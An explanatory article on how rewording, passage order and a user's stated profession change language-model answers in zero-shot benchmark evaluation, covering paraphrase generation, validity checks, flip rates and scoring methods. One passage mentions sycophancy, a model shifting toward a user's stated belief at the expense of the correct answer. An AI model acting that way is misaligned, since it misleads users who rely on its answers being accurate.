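# How wording, placement and claimed expertise change language-model answers in zero-shot evaluation

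## What is being tested, and which changes to a prompt should not matter

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. To measure how well a model answers a certain kind of question, evaluators use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They put each question to the model and count how many it gets right. The evaluation is zero-shot if the prompt contains only the question and any material needed to answer it, with no solved examples.

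Researchers also use "zero-shot" when a model is given a kind of task it wasn't trained on. The two senses are independent. If a model was trained on thousands of yes/no questions, a test is still zero-shot in the first sense as long as the prompt contains no solved examples.

Many people who rely on benchmark scores never see a prompt. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments on draft guidance for such tests from business decision-makers and procurement specialists as well as the people who run the tests. Such readers usually see a single percentage. To produce it, an evaluator had to decide how to phrase the question, where to put the text it refers to and what to tell the model about the user, and could have made each of these decisions differently without changing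 any correct answer.

### From a question to a score

A benchmark is made up of items. Each item is a question with a reference answer and, in a reading test, the passage that supports the answer. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains 16,000 yes/no items built from questions that people typed into Google. For each item, an annotator checked that the question was clear and asked for a fact, found a Wikipedia passage that answered it, and marked the answer "yes" or "no". One question is whether Michigan has any nuclear power plants. The passage mentions three plants that supply about 30% of the state's electricity, and the reference answer is "yes".

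A template turns the item into a prompt. It has fixed text and layout, with slots for the question and the passage. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, describe templates as functions that map an item to text. They wrote a large set for T0, a language model they trained on many tasks written as prompts. Evaluators usually use the same template for every item, so a quirk in its wording affects every item.

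The evaluator then classifies the model's output as "yes" or "no", either by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two words or by extracting the answer from a written reply. Each answer scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the average score over all items.

Accuracy can mean two things. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces statistical guidance from February 2026, distinguishes performance on the benchmark's exact questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often want the second, and those who do presumably also want the figure to hold for more than one template, since real users do not phrase their questions in the evaluator's words.

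A yes/no score also needs a baseline. In BoolQ's training set, 62.31% of the reference answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 62% on it.

### One item in four versions

Here is an invented item in the style of BoolQ. The reference answer is "no".

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Passage-first | Passage: Arteries carry blood away from the heart. In most of them the blood is rich in oxygen. The pulmonary arteries, which run from the heart to the lungs, carry blood that is low in oxygen. Question: Do all arteries carry oxygen-rich blood? Answer yes or no. |
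| Question-first | Question: Do all arteries carry oxygen-rich blood? Passage: Arteries carry blood away from the heart. In most of them the blood is rich in oxygen. The pulmonary arteries, which run from the heart to the lungs, carry blood that is low in oxygen. Answer yes or no. |
| Reworded | Passage: Arteries carry blood away from the heart. In most of them the blood is rich in oxygen. The pulmonary arteries, which run from the heart to the lungs, carry blood that is low in oxygen. Question: Is the blood in every artery rich in oxygen? Answer yes or no. |
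| With a stated profession | I'm a doctor. Passage: Arteries carry blood away from the heart. In most of them the blood is rich in oxygen. The pulmonary arteries, which run from the heart to the lungs, carry blood that is low in oxygen. Question: Do all arteries carry oxygen-rich blood? Answer yes or no. |

Each version differs from the passage-first prompt in only one way. The instruction to answer yes or no always stays at the end, because moving it would be a second change.

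Published templates seldom differ in only one respect. Webson and colleagues gathered theirs from 36 contributors and encouraged them to vary the style and the order of the material, because the aim was to train a model that could handle variety. Nine of the ten BoolQ templates in the T0 collection put the passage before the question. The tenth opens with "Based on the following passage", then gives the question and the passage. One of the nine is almost the same, but gives the passage first and continues "Based on the previous passage". These two differ only in order and one word, so comparing them is a fair test of order.

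Most other pairs of templates in the collection differ in several ways at once. Three of the ten templates ask for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". One has the heading "EXAM". Another follows the passage with "Having read that, I wonder" and doesn't state the permitted answers. If a model scored higher with the "EXAM" template than with the "I wonder" template, nobody could tell from those two scores which difference was responsible.

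### Why the answer should stay the same

If a change to the prompt does not change the correct answer, it should not change the model's answer either. A model that answers "no" to the first artery prompt should also answer "no" to the other three. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores change when the prompt changes but the correct answer stays the same.

The principle comes from software testing. Engineers often cannot say what a program's correct output is, but they can say how two of its outputs should be related. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that such a link is called a metamorphic relation, and notes that most of the relations used for language models require the output to stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) describes the version for language systems, an invariance test, which changes the input in a way that preserves the label and requires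 the same prediction. *TestifAI* (2026) applies the same requirement to deep learning systems generally, including image classifiers.

An invariance test needs no reference answers, because if a model answers "yes" to one wording of the artery question and "no" to an equivalent one, at least one answer is wrong. The test therefore takes little work and can be used on questions that nobody has labelled yet.

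Agreement between a model's answers to different prompts does not show that the answers are right. A model that replies "yes" to everything passes every invariance test on yes/no questions. Tests in which the right answer should change are limited too. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* points out that such a test fails any model whose output stays the same, so it cannot distinguish a model that confidently gives the same answer every time from one that reasons correctly but ignores a single input. Consistency across prompts is therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy, but is a poor substitute for it.

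*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats changes to the prompt as the main measuring instrument, because developers can train on a fixed test once it is public. The changes it lists include wording, the order of evidence, role framing and cues of authority. This is a good reason to vary prompts, but the method depends on knowing which changes should make no difference, and working that out takes some care.

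### Where the principle stops

Rewording is the riskiest change in the table. A paraphrase is a rewording meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, but it can change the answer by accident. For example, removing "all" from the artery question gives "Do arteries carry oxygen-rich blood?" Most people would answer "yes", since most arteries do. The two questions look nearly the same, but a model that switched its answer would have interpreted both correctly.

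Rewording a real benchmark question can also change its meaning. One BoolQ question is whether it is legal to break out of prison in Germany. The reference answer is "yes", because according to the passage escapees there face no charge if they break no other law. An evaluator might treat "Can prisoners in Germany escape without being charged?" as equivalent, but a lawyer might object that an act can be unlawful and still carry no penalty. Automatic checks are of limited help, because the best tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models.

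The reference answer can also be wrong or debatable. BoolQ reports that its original annotations agreed 90% of the time with the labels three of its authors carefully assigned to 110 items. Of the remaining items, six were ambiguous or debatable and five were annotator mistakes. Two sensible readers can disagree on a debatable item even when the wording is the same, so a change of answer there is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

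Moving the passage is a cleaner test. The question and the facts stay the same, and only a word like "previous" or "following" needs rewriting, so it is hard to think of a good reason for the answer to change.

The claim "I'm a doctor" falls between the two. A stated profession is a proper reason for a reply to differ in vocabulary, length or how much it explains, and it can also affect how cautious the reply should be. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, an assistant asked for risky advice should consider how much knowledge or skill the user needs to manage the risk. In one example, a user asks how to work a chainsaw, and the recommended reply assumes a beginner and suggests professional guidance. A user who had said she was a tree surgeon could reasonably get a different reply.

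Wording, placement and claimed expertise do not affect whether all arteries carry oxygen-rich blood. For a few questions, however, the correct answer does depend on the user's profession. One example is "Am I allowed to prescribe antibiotics?" Another is "Is acute pain the same as severe pain?" Doctors use "acute" for pain that comes on suddenly or lasts a short time, while many other people use it for intense pain, so the user's profession is a clue to what the question means. An evaluator who wants to test the effect of a stated profession should leave such items out. If the prompt includes a passage that settles the question, most of the ambiguity is removed.

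### Who the user is and whom the model plays

"I'm a doctor" is a stated identity, something users say about themselves, while "You are a doctor" is an assigned persona, a role given to the model. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, use the same distinction to divide the research into personalization, where the persona is the user's, and role-playing, where it is the model's. *AI YOU Town* (2026) still uses this division.

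An assigned persona is an instruction. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, define it as a role that describes how the user expects the model to behave. A prompt in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) opens with "You are embodying the role of" and the character's name, followed by instructions to reflect that character's experiences, beliefs and vocabulary and never to step out of the part. If a model playing a medieval physician under these instructions denies that blood circulates, its answer is false, but it has followed the instructions. The principle that the answer should stay the same therefore does not straightforwardly apply to assigned personas.

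A user who states their identity gives no such instruction. They still want to know whether the statement about arteries is true, so no instruction justifies a different answer.

Some T0 templates already included a stated identity, though their writers wanted variety and were not testing for this effect. A template for spotting duplicate questions begins "I'm an administrator on the website Quora", and one for a reading test includes "I am grading my students' exercises". Another template for that test has the user say that a particular answer seems valid and ask the model to confirm it. Unlike "I'm a doctor" on its own, this gives the model an opinion to agree with, so it could lead to sycophancy, in which a model moves towards the user's stated belief at the expense of the correct answer.

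### The same accuracy with different answers

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same 20 yes/no items twice, once with the passage first and once with the question first, and every reply is a clear "yes" or "no".

| | Right with question first | Wrong with question first |
|---|---|---|
| Right with passage first | 15 items | 1 item |
| Wrong with passage first | 1 item | 3 items |

The model gets 15 + 1 = 16 of the 20 items right, or 80%, whether the passage or the question comes first. But switching the order changes its answer on two items, one from right to wrong and the other from wrong to right, which someone comparing only the two scores would miss.

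The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes between two prompts, whether or not accuracy changes. Here it is 10%. Write *b* for the number of items that are right only under the first prompt, *c* for the number right only under the second, and *n* for the number of items. Then

change in accuracy = (*c* − *b*) / *n*

flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*

Gains and losses cancel in the first formula but add up in the second, so the change in accuracy, in either direction, can never exceed the flip rate but can be much smaller. If the model made four errors under each prompt, but on entirely different items, both scores would still be 80% even though its answers had changed on eight items, or 40% of the test. Some answers may also flip between two runs of the same prompt, because models often generate text partly at random. An evaluator needs repeated runs to separate these flips from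 the effect of the prompt.

Yes/no items need one more measure, the yes-rate, which is the share of items to which the model answers "yes". Suppose 12 of the 20 reference answers are "yes", and the model also answers "yes" 12 times when the passage comes first, a yes-rate of 60%. If both flips go from "no" to "yes", one on an item where "yes" is correct and one on an item where it is not, accuracy stays at 80% but the yes-rate rises to 70%. If one flip goes each way, on two items where "yes" is correct, accuracy and yes-rate both stay the same, and only the flip rate shows the change.

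## Writing several wordings of the same question

An evaluator has to run a test with more than one wording to find out whether the score depends on the wording. Badly made paraphrases can lower accuracy by themselves, because if a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, a right answer to the new question will count as wrong.

### Which part to reword

The prompt for a yes/no item has an instruction, a question and a layout, and an evaluator can change each one independently.

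| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer yes or no. | Reply with either "yes" or "no". |
| Question | Do all arteries carry oxygen-rich blood? | Is the blood in every artery rich in oxygen? |
| Layout | Question: Do all arteries carry oxygen-rich blood? | QUESTION - Do all arteries carry oxygen-rich blood? |

The instruction is part of the template, so an evaluator can write and check a new wording once and use it for every item. Questions have to be reworded and checked one at a time. Five rewordings of each of 3,000 questions make 15,000 new sentences, and any of them could contain a mistake. Layout is the easiest to vary, since a program can do it without changing the words.

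An evaluator who has tested several versions of one part of a prompt, such as its layout, still knows little about how changing another part, such as the instruction, would affect scores. *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that varies one part of a prompt at a time. Changing only the format hardly affected GPT-4o-mini's scores on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it had a larger effect on the model's scores on a reading test.

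### Making the wordings

People can write new wordings by hand, which is practical for instructions but slow for questions. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) wrote and checked 13 instruction templates for each dataset in *DOVE*, drawing on the formats of established benchmarks.

Rules work well for generating variations in layout. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar of prompt formats. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar lists the permitted separators, spacing, capitalisation and ways of numbering the options, and treats two formats as equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors. A program can then produce hundreds of formats, and nobody has to check each one for meaning because the words stay the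 same.

For questions and longer instructions, most researchers now use a language model to write the alternative wordings. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to rephrase an existing instruction, to describe the task and then write instructions for it, and to do that describing and writing in three separate steps. This gave them more than 200 candidate instructions per task.

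Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, instead had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each question, telling it to preserve the meaning, keep questions as questions and avoid negations. The last condition is especially useful for yes/no items. "Do some arteries carry oxygen-poor blood?" asks about the same fact as the original artery question, but its correct answer is "yes" instead of "no", so it would make a good extra item but isn't a paraphrase.

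Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brittlebench* that a model may standardise the language of questions as it paraphrases them, which could make them easier. Checking that the paraphrases keep the original meaning won't reveal this. Real users write fragments, use regional words and leave things out, so a set written entirely by a model probably understates how much users' phrasing matters.

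### Checking that the meaning survived

For this check, Romanou and colleagues treat a reworded question as having the same meaning if the reference answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. A change of tone is therefore harmless, but losing a small word may not be. The few failures they found included questions in which a program had split up "greater than" or deleted "of" or "to" from a phrase relating two quantities.

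Failure rates vary a good deal with the task and the method. Mizrahi and colleagues read all their generated instructions and accepted 90% of those for simple language tasks and 84% of those for harder reasoning tasks. No method was reliably the best. Describing the task first gave 96% acceptable instructions on the simple tasks but only 81% on the harder ones. In *PromptSuite*, two annotators accepted 96% of 100 paraphrases. One rejected paraphrase replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone", which is close in meaning but more ambiguous.

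These rates can be larger than the effects under study. If 4% of the rewordings reverse the correct answer, a model that reads every question perfectly will lose up to four points. An evaluator could easily mistake that loss for prompt sensitivity.

People who rate paraphrases may stop paying attention because nearly all the paraphrases look fine. To counter this, Romanou and colleagues included some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample. Three annotators rated each paraphrase from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. A second language model that did the same rating matched the rounded human average 83% of the time.

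Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, used a stricter filter. Two model judges compared each rewritten prompt with the original and answered whether the two were equivalent, whether the rewrite kept every constraint, whether it was natural English, and whether the wording had really changed. A single "no" from either judge excluded the rewrite, which removed 23 of 285. The researchers did not repair the rejected prompts. They also read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no changes in meaning.

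Lunardi and colleagues relied on a weaker check. Models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added, which they took as a sign that the paraphrases were varied but faithful. However, the number of distinct answers to a question cannot fall as wordings are added, and unfaithful paraphrases would raise it too. They left manual checks for future work, so some of the losses they report may come from questions damaged by paraphrasing.

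### Early results on layout and instructions

Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that a prompt's layout alone could greatly change a model's score. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, drew ten equivalent formats for each, and measured the gap between the best and worst format. The median gap was 7.5 points, which is a better guide to what an evaluator would have seen than the often-quoted largest gap of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The prompts contained one or five solved examples, so these figures don't come from zero-shot tests.

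Layout also affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points under another. In about three quarters of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who used only one format would have had good reason to trust a wrong or incomplete conclusion.

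Mizrahi and colleagues then tested reworded instructions on a much larger scale. They ran 20 models on 39 tasks and collected about 6.5 million results, each from one model answering one question under one instruction. Most prompts had no solved examples, although those for the harder reasoning tasks included an example of the answer format.

To see whether different instructions ranked the models in the same order, they used Kendall's *W*. With *m* instructions and *n* models, let *R*ᵢ be the sum of the ranks that model *i* receives and *R̄* the average of those sums. Then

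*W* = 12 Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

If two instructions both rank three models 1, 2, 3, the models' ranks sum to 2, 4 and 6, and *W* is 1. If the second instruction reverses the order, every sum is 4 and *W* is 0. *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the 15 harder ones. The model T0pp ranked first on a reasoning task under one instruction and ninth under another.

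Very small edits could have large and opposite effects on different models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger model from the same family, by 46%. Neither word seems to describe the task better in general. Some of the variation may also come from scoring, since many of the tasks required an exact match and a correct answer in an unexpected form counted as wrong.

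*DOVE* (Habba and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 versions of the instruction, six sets of symbols for labelling the options, seven separators between options and six ways of ordering them. Each combination was used with and without solved examples, which gives 13 × 6 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 6,552 prompts for every question. The collection holds more than 250 million outputs, all from models with one to eight billion parameters.

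Habba and colleagues found that OLMo, a model with seven billion parameters, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, depending on how the prompt was written and the options were ordered. This range is weak evidence about wording, because one of the option orders puts the correct answer first, and a model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and close to zero with some others. To isolate the effect of the instruction, they averaged each instruction's score over all the other variations in the prompt. For Mistral, another model they tested, the best and worst instructions then differed by eight points, which is still enough to matter. Adding five solved examples usually narrowed the range of scores, so testing several wordings is especially important in zero-shot evaluations, which provide no examples.

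### Rewording the questions themselves

Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models zero-shot on six multiple-choice benchmarks with almost 53,000 questions in total. They gave each model the original wording of each question and five rewordings, keeping the instruction and the order of the options fixed. On average, a model's answers differed across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

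Most models also scored lower on reworded questions. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. This count may overstate the effect, because a model could be classed as "worse" after losing only a fraction of a point. The researchers compared each original score with 1,000 scores from random mixtures of wordings, and over thousands of questions those scores barely differ.

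The ranking of the models hardly changed. I think this is compatible with the result of Mizrahi and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict, because a new instruction applies to every item and can push all the answers the same way, whereas rewording one question affects only that question.

Over thousands of questions, the gains and losses largely cancel out. The 34 models' average accuracy also ranged from 24% to 87%, and differences that wide are hard to reverse.

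Consistency correlated positively with accuracy among the larger models (0.79) but negatively among those with up to 15 billion parameters (−0.51). Four of the small models have identical scores on all six benchmarks, all between 22% and 27%, as would happen if they always chose the same option. They would then be perfectly consistent, as would a model that answers "yes" to every question. Lunardi and colleagues left out BoolQ because it has only two possible answers, so their percentages don't transfer directly to yes/no items.

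In 2026, Romanou and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, using six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o reworded each question in three ways: by replacing words, by restructuring the sentence, and freely. For comparison, they added typos, with a 50% chance for each word, and put five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original | Words replaced | Sentence restructured | Free rewording | Typos | Quotation marks |
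|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 74.0 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 75.7 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 34.2 | 21.9 |

For most of these models, a careful paraphrase changed average accuracy by about a point or less. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy improved. Typos lowered accuracy far more, but the test misspelled half the words, which few users do.

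GPT-5 is the exception, losing about five points under every kind of paraphrase. The new wording may not be the cause, because GPT-5 also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra spacing around punctuation. Each prompt ran only once, so the effect of the prompt can't be separated from ordinary variation between runs. The small average changes for the other models don't show that their answers stayed the same, since flips in opposite directions cancel out.

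### Rewording the answer options

In many multiple-choice tests, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each option, so the wording of the options also matters. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, generated up to five alternative wordings for each option and removed any that matched a wording of a different option.

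Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy on a set of school science questions by about 8 points for a model with one billion parameters and by about 14 for models with three and eight billion. Replacing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. Changes in these directions are expected, because choosing the most probable wording helps whichever option receives it, but their size suggests that many answers under the standard wording depend on which option is phrased more familiarly.

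ParaEval scores each option on its most probable wording, which gives every option the same advantage. The test used two English models trained on the same documents, except that one model's set had been translated into Spanish and back, so the models saw the same facts in different words. On the science questions, they differed by 2.3 points under standard scoring and by 0.1 under ParaEval. On HellaSwag, the model that led by 4.4 points under standard scoring trailed by 1.3 under ParaEval. Most of these tests used five solved examples, so they were not zero-shot.

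"Yes" and "no" have few paraphrases. The closest alternative is "True" and "False", which three of the T0 templates for BoolQ use. An evaluator who makes this substitution should treat it as a separate change, because it alters the words being scored as well as the instruction.

### A null result from October 2026

Li and colleagues studied how models choose between helping a person or animal who is at little risk and saving an object that is about to be damaged. In one prompt, steady rain is falling on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model must say which it would deal with first. To check whether their findings depended on the wording, they compared 262 prompts with the paraphrases that had passed their two judges. They ran each version four times on four recent models.

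| Model | Change in how often it put the person or animal first, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

All four intervals include zero. So do the four intervals for a second measure, the share of prompts on which the model put the person or animal first at least once in four runs. This is reasonable evidence against a large overall shift for DeepSeek and Kimi, but hardly any for Jev, whose interval includes a fall of 22 points. The intervals are wide partly because the 262 prompts are variations on only 34 basic situations.

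The comparison also uses overall rates of choice, so a model could have changed its choice on many individual prompts without changing the total. It doesn't measure accuracy, because there was no correct answer. Each prompt had only one paraphrase, written by one model under strict instructions. Li and colleagues say the result doesn't show that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

### How far results from small models carry over

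Much of the evidence for large effects comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the size of those effects is a poor guide to their size in stronger models. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost 22 points but Claude Opus 4.5's by less than two. Typos had a more consistent effect, lowering scores by several points at every model size. Careful paraphrases produced only a small average change, even in most of the small models that Romanou and colleagues tested.

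The best wording for one model may not be the best for another. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked correlated only weakly between models, and the "lacks" example shows the same problem within a single model family. A wording chosen on a cheap model may therefore not suit an expensive one. Sensitivity to how options are phrased does seem to persist across models, since Janeiro and colleagues report the same pattern in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

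There is little evidence on how much rewording a question affects current models that reason at length. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Li and colleagues used each model's lowest reasoning setting for their paraphrases.

### Building a set of wordings

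The following rules are a reasonable starting point for a yes/no evaluation.

- Change one part at a time. When rewording the question, keep the instruction, the passage, its position and the permitted answers exactly the same.
- Start with instructions, because they are cheap to check and each one affects the whole test. Five to ten is a sensible number for a first run. Then reword the questions, with perhaps three to five versions of each.
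- Write some of the wordings by hand, preferably from real users' messages, and generate the rest with a model that isn't being tested.
- Tell the paraphrasing model to keep every number, name, negation and word such as "all", "some", "must" or "may". Reject any version that turns a "yes" into a "no".
- Give the reworded question and its passage to someone who hasn't seen the reference answer, and ask them to answer it. This catches changes that are easy to miss when comparing two similar sentences. If there are too many to read, use two model judges and have a person read a random sample with a few bad paraphrases mixed in.
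- Discard doubtful wordings before running any model, and don't remove one later because it gave a low score.
- Run the original wording several times as a control. Even with identical prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its choice at least once in four runs on 35% of Li and colleagues' prompts.
- Use the same set for every model and save the answer to each item, so that flips remain visible when the average doesn't move.

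## Scoring the answers so that format errors are not counted as wording effects

A program marks the model's answer to each item under each wording. A new wording can change the form of a reply without changing the answer. If the program then fails to recognise the answer, the lost mark looks like prompt sensitivity.

### Three ways to mark a reply

In an invented example, a passage reports that a drug lowers blood pressure in most patients. The question is whether the drug lowers blood pressure, and the reference answer is "yes". One template ends with "Answer yes or no", and the model correctly replies "Yes". Another ends with "What does the passage tell us?", and the model replies "It does, in most patients", which is also correct.

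Option-probability scoring ignores the written reply. The evaluator ends the prompt where the answer should begin, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each permitted word as the next one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the calculation for "Yes" and "No":

Δ = log *P*(Yes | prompt) − log *P*(No | prompt)

The answer counts as "yes" if Δ is above zero. Suppose that after the second template the model gives a probability of 70% to "It", 4% to "Yes" and 2% to "No". Δ is then positive and the item counts as correct, even though the model would rarely start its reply with either "Yes" or "No".

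In generated-answer scoring, the model writes its reply and a rule extracts the answer. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of models that read medical images, uses a keyword rule for yes/no questions. Words such as "yes", "present" and "confirmed" count as affirmative, and "no", "absent" and "not seen" as negative. If the keywords don't settle it, the rule checks how the reply begins. "It does, in most patients" contains none of these keywords and begins with "It", so such a rule would find no answer. The evaluator would then have to drop the item or mark it wrong, but only under the second template.

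Adding "it does" to the keywords would fix the scoring of this reply but create a new error. If the question were whether the drug lowers blood pressure in every patient, the same five words would mean "no".

A model judge is a second language model used to check whether a reply matches the reference answer. It is also given the question, so it can in principle tell these two cases apart.

The choice matters most when many replies change form. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly under both templates, but under the second it phrases ten of the correct answers in a form the rule can't parse. Its score falls to 70% if those ten count as wrong, or to 70/90, about 78%, if the evaluator drops them. A judge that reads every reply correctly gives 80% under both templates.

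### Different methods, different scores

Option-probability scoring became common partly because, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. The method also needs no rule for extracting answers and gives a repeatable score. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) still cites both advantages.

Scoring by first-letter probability suits chat models less well, because they may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the option letter that a model rated most probable as its first word with the answer it then wrote. On MMLU, the two differed for 51.4% of questions with Llama2-7b-Chat, which scored 34.9% by first-letter probability and 41.0% by its written answers. With Mixtral, a larger model, they differed for only 9.0% of questions, and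 the two scores were almost equal.

Scoring a model by its generated answers can give a higher or lower result than scoring it by option probability. On a cybersecurity test in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-4 got 86.6% by option probability and 45.7% by generated answers, while Qwen3.6 got 59.2% and 85.9%. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) also reports higher scores by option probability for a medical model.

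Some of these gaps arise because the scoring program looks for the answer in the wrong place. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports that one Qwen model scored 77.2% on a sample of MMLU questions when it wrote its answers. When the program instead read letter probabilities at the first position of a chat reply, the model scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.

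Scores from different extraction rules can differ just as widely. Verma scored the same saved replies to 1,319 school mathematics problems with three rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

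A scoring rule can also be unfair to particular models. In *ABCD* (2026), the first extraction rule found an answer in over 95% of replies from most models, but in only 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting such as missing spaces. Berriche and colleagues tested one model that scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the reference answer and 80.0% when only the beginning of the reply had to match.

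### The case that sensitivity is an artefact

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring errors of this kind account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier research. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

Three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA cover school science, and GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science. The other three require free-form answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and short facts (SimpleQA). Each benchmark had 12 templates, and the multiple-choice tests all used the same 12.

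Hua and colleagues scored the multiple-choice answers of the four open models by option probability. They then had all seven models write answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer matched the reference. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, accuracy by option probability ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini judged the written answers, the standard deviation was about half a percentage point.

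Guessing would score 25% on questions with four options. Gemma-2 was right about 90% of the time when it wrote its answers, so the low scores almost certainly reflect the scoring. Some templates make such a failure easy. In one, the reply must begin "I have chosen option", so its first word can't be the option's label. Four of the 12 templates number the options and the other eight use letters, so the templates differ in more than wording.

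The result also holds with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which gave nearly the same means and standard deviations on ARC-Challenge. It holds for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat too, where switching to a judge cut the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018.

Hua and colleagues also measured whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. For each pair of templates they calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

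*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

where *K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates. Its last column comes from a separate check in which people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Four open models, option probability | Same four models, judge | All seven models, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
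|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |

On NarrativeQA, the usual automatic score counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half credit against "50 years". Replacing that score with the judge raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. On MATH, the correlation was 0.96 with either method, because the extraction rule already treated equivalent expressions as equal.

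The MATH result suggests that a careful rule can be as stable as a judge, though those prompts weren't zero-shot because they included solved examples. The multiple-choice comparison can't show whether this is true, because Hua and colleagues switched from probabilities to written answers and from a fixed calculation to a judge at the same time. They didn't try an extraction rule on the written answers.

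### Single answers still change

Better scoring removes much of the variation in average scores between templates, but many individual answers still depend on the template. In the human check on GPQA, 48% of the sampled questions were answered correctly under at least one of the 12 templates and incorrectly under at least one other. People marked these answers, so a faulty extraction rule can't explain the changes. Randomness in generation is also an unlikely cause, because the models always chose the most probable next word.

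Hua and colleagues combined all six benchmarks, found that 73% of questions kept the same mark across templates, and concluded that templates have minimal impact on correctness. The mark still changed on the other 27%. A question counts as changed if even one of its 12 results differs, so 27% isn't the rate at which marks flip between two prompts. It also leaves out cases in which a model moves from one wrong option to another.

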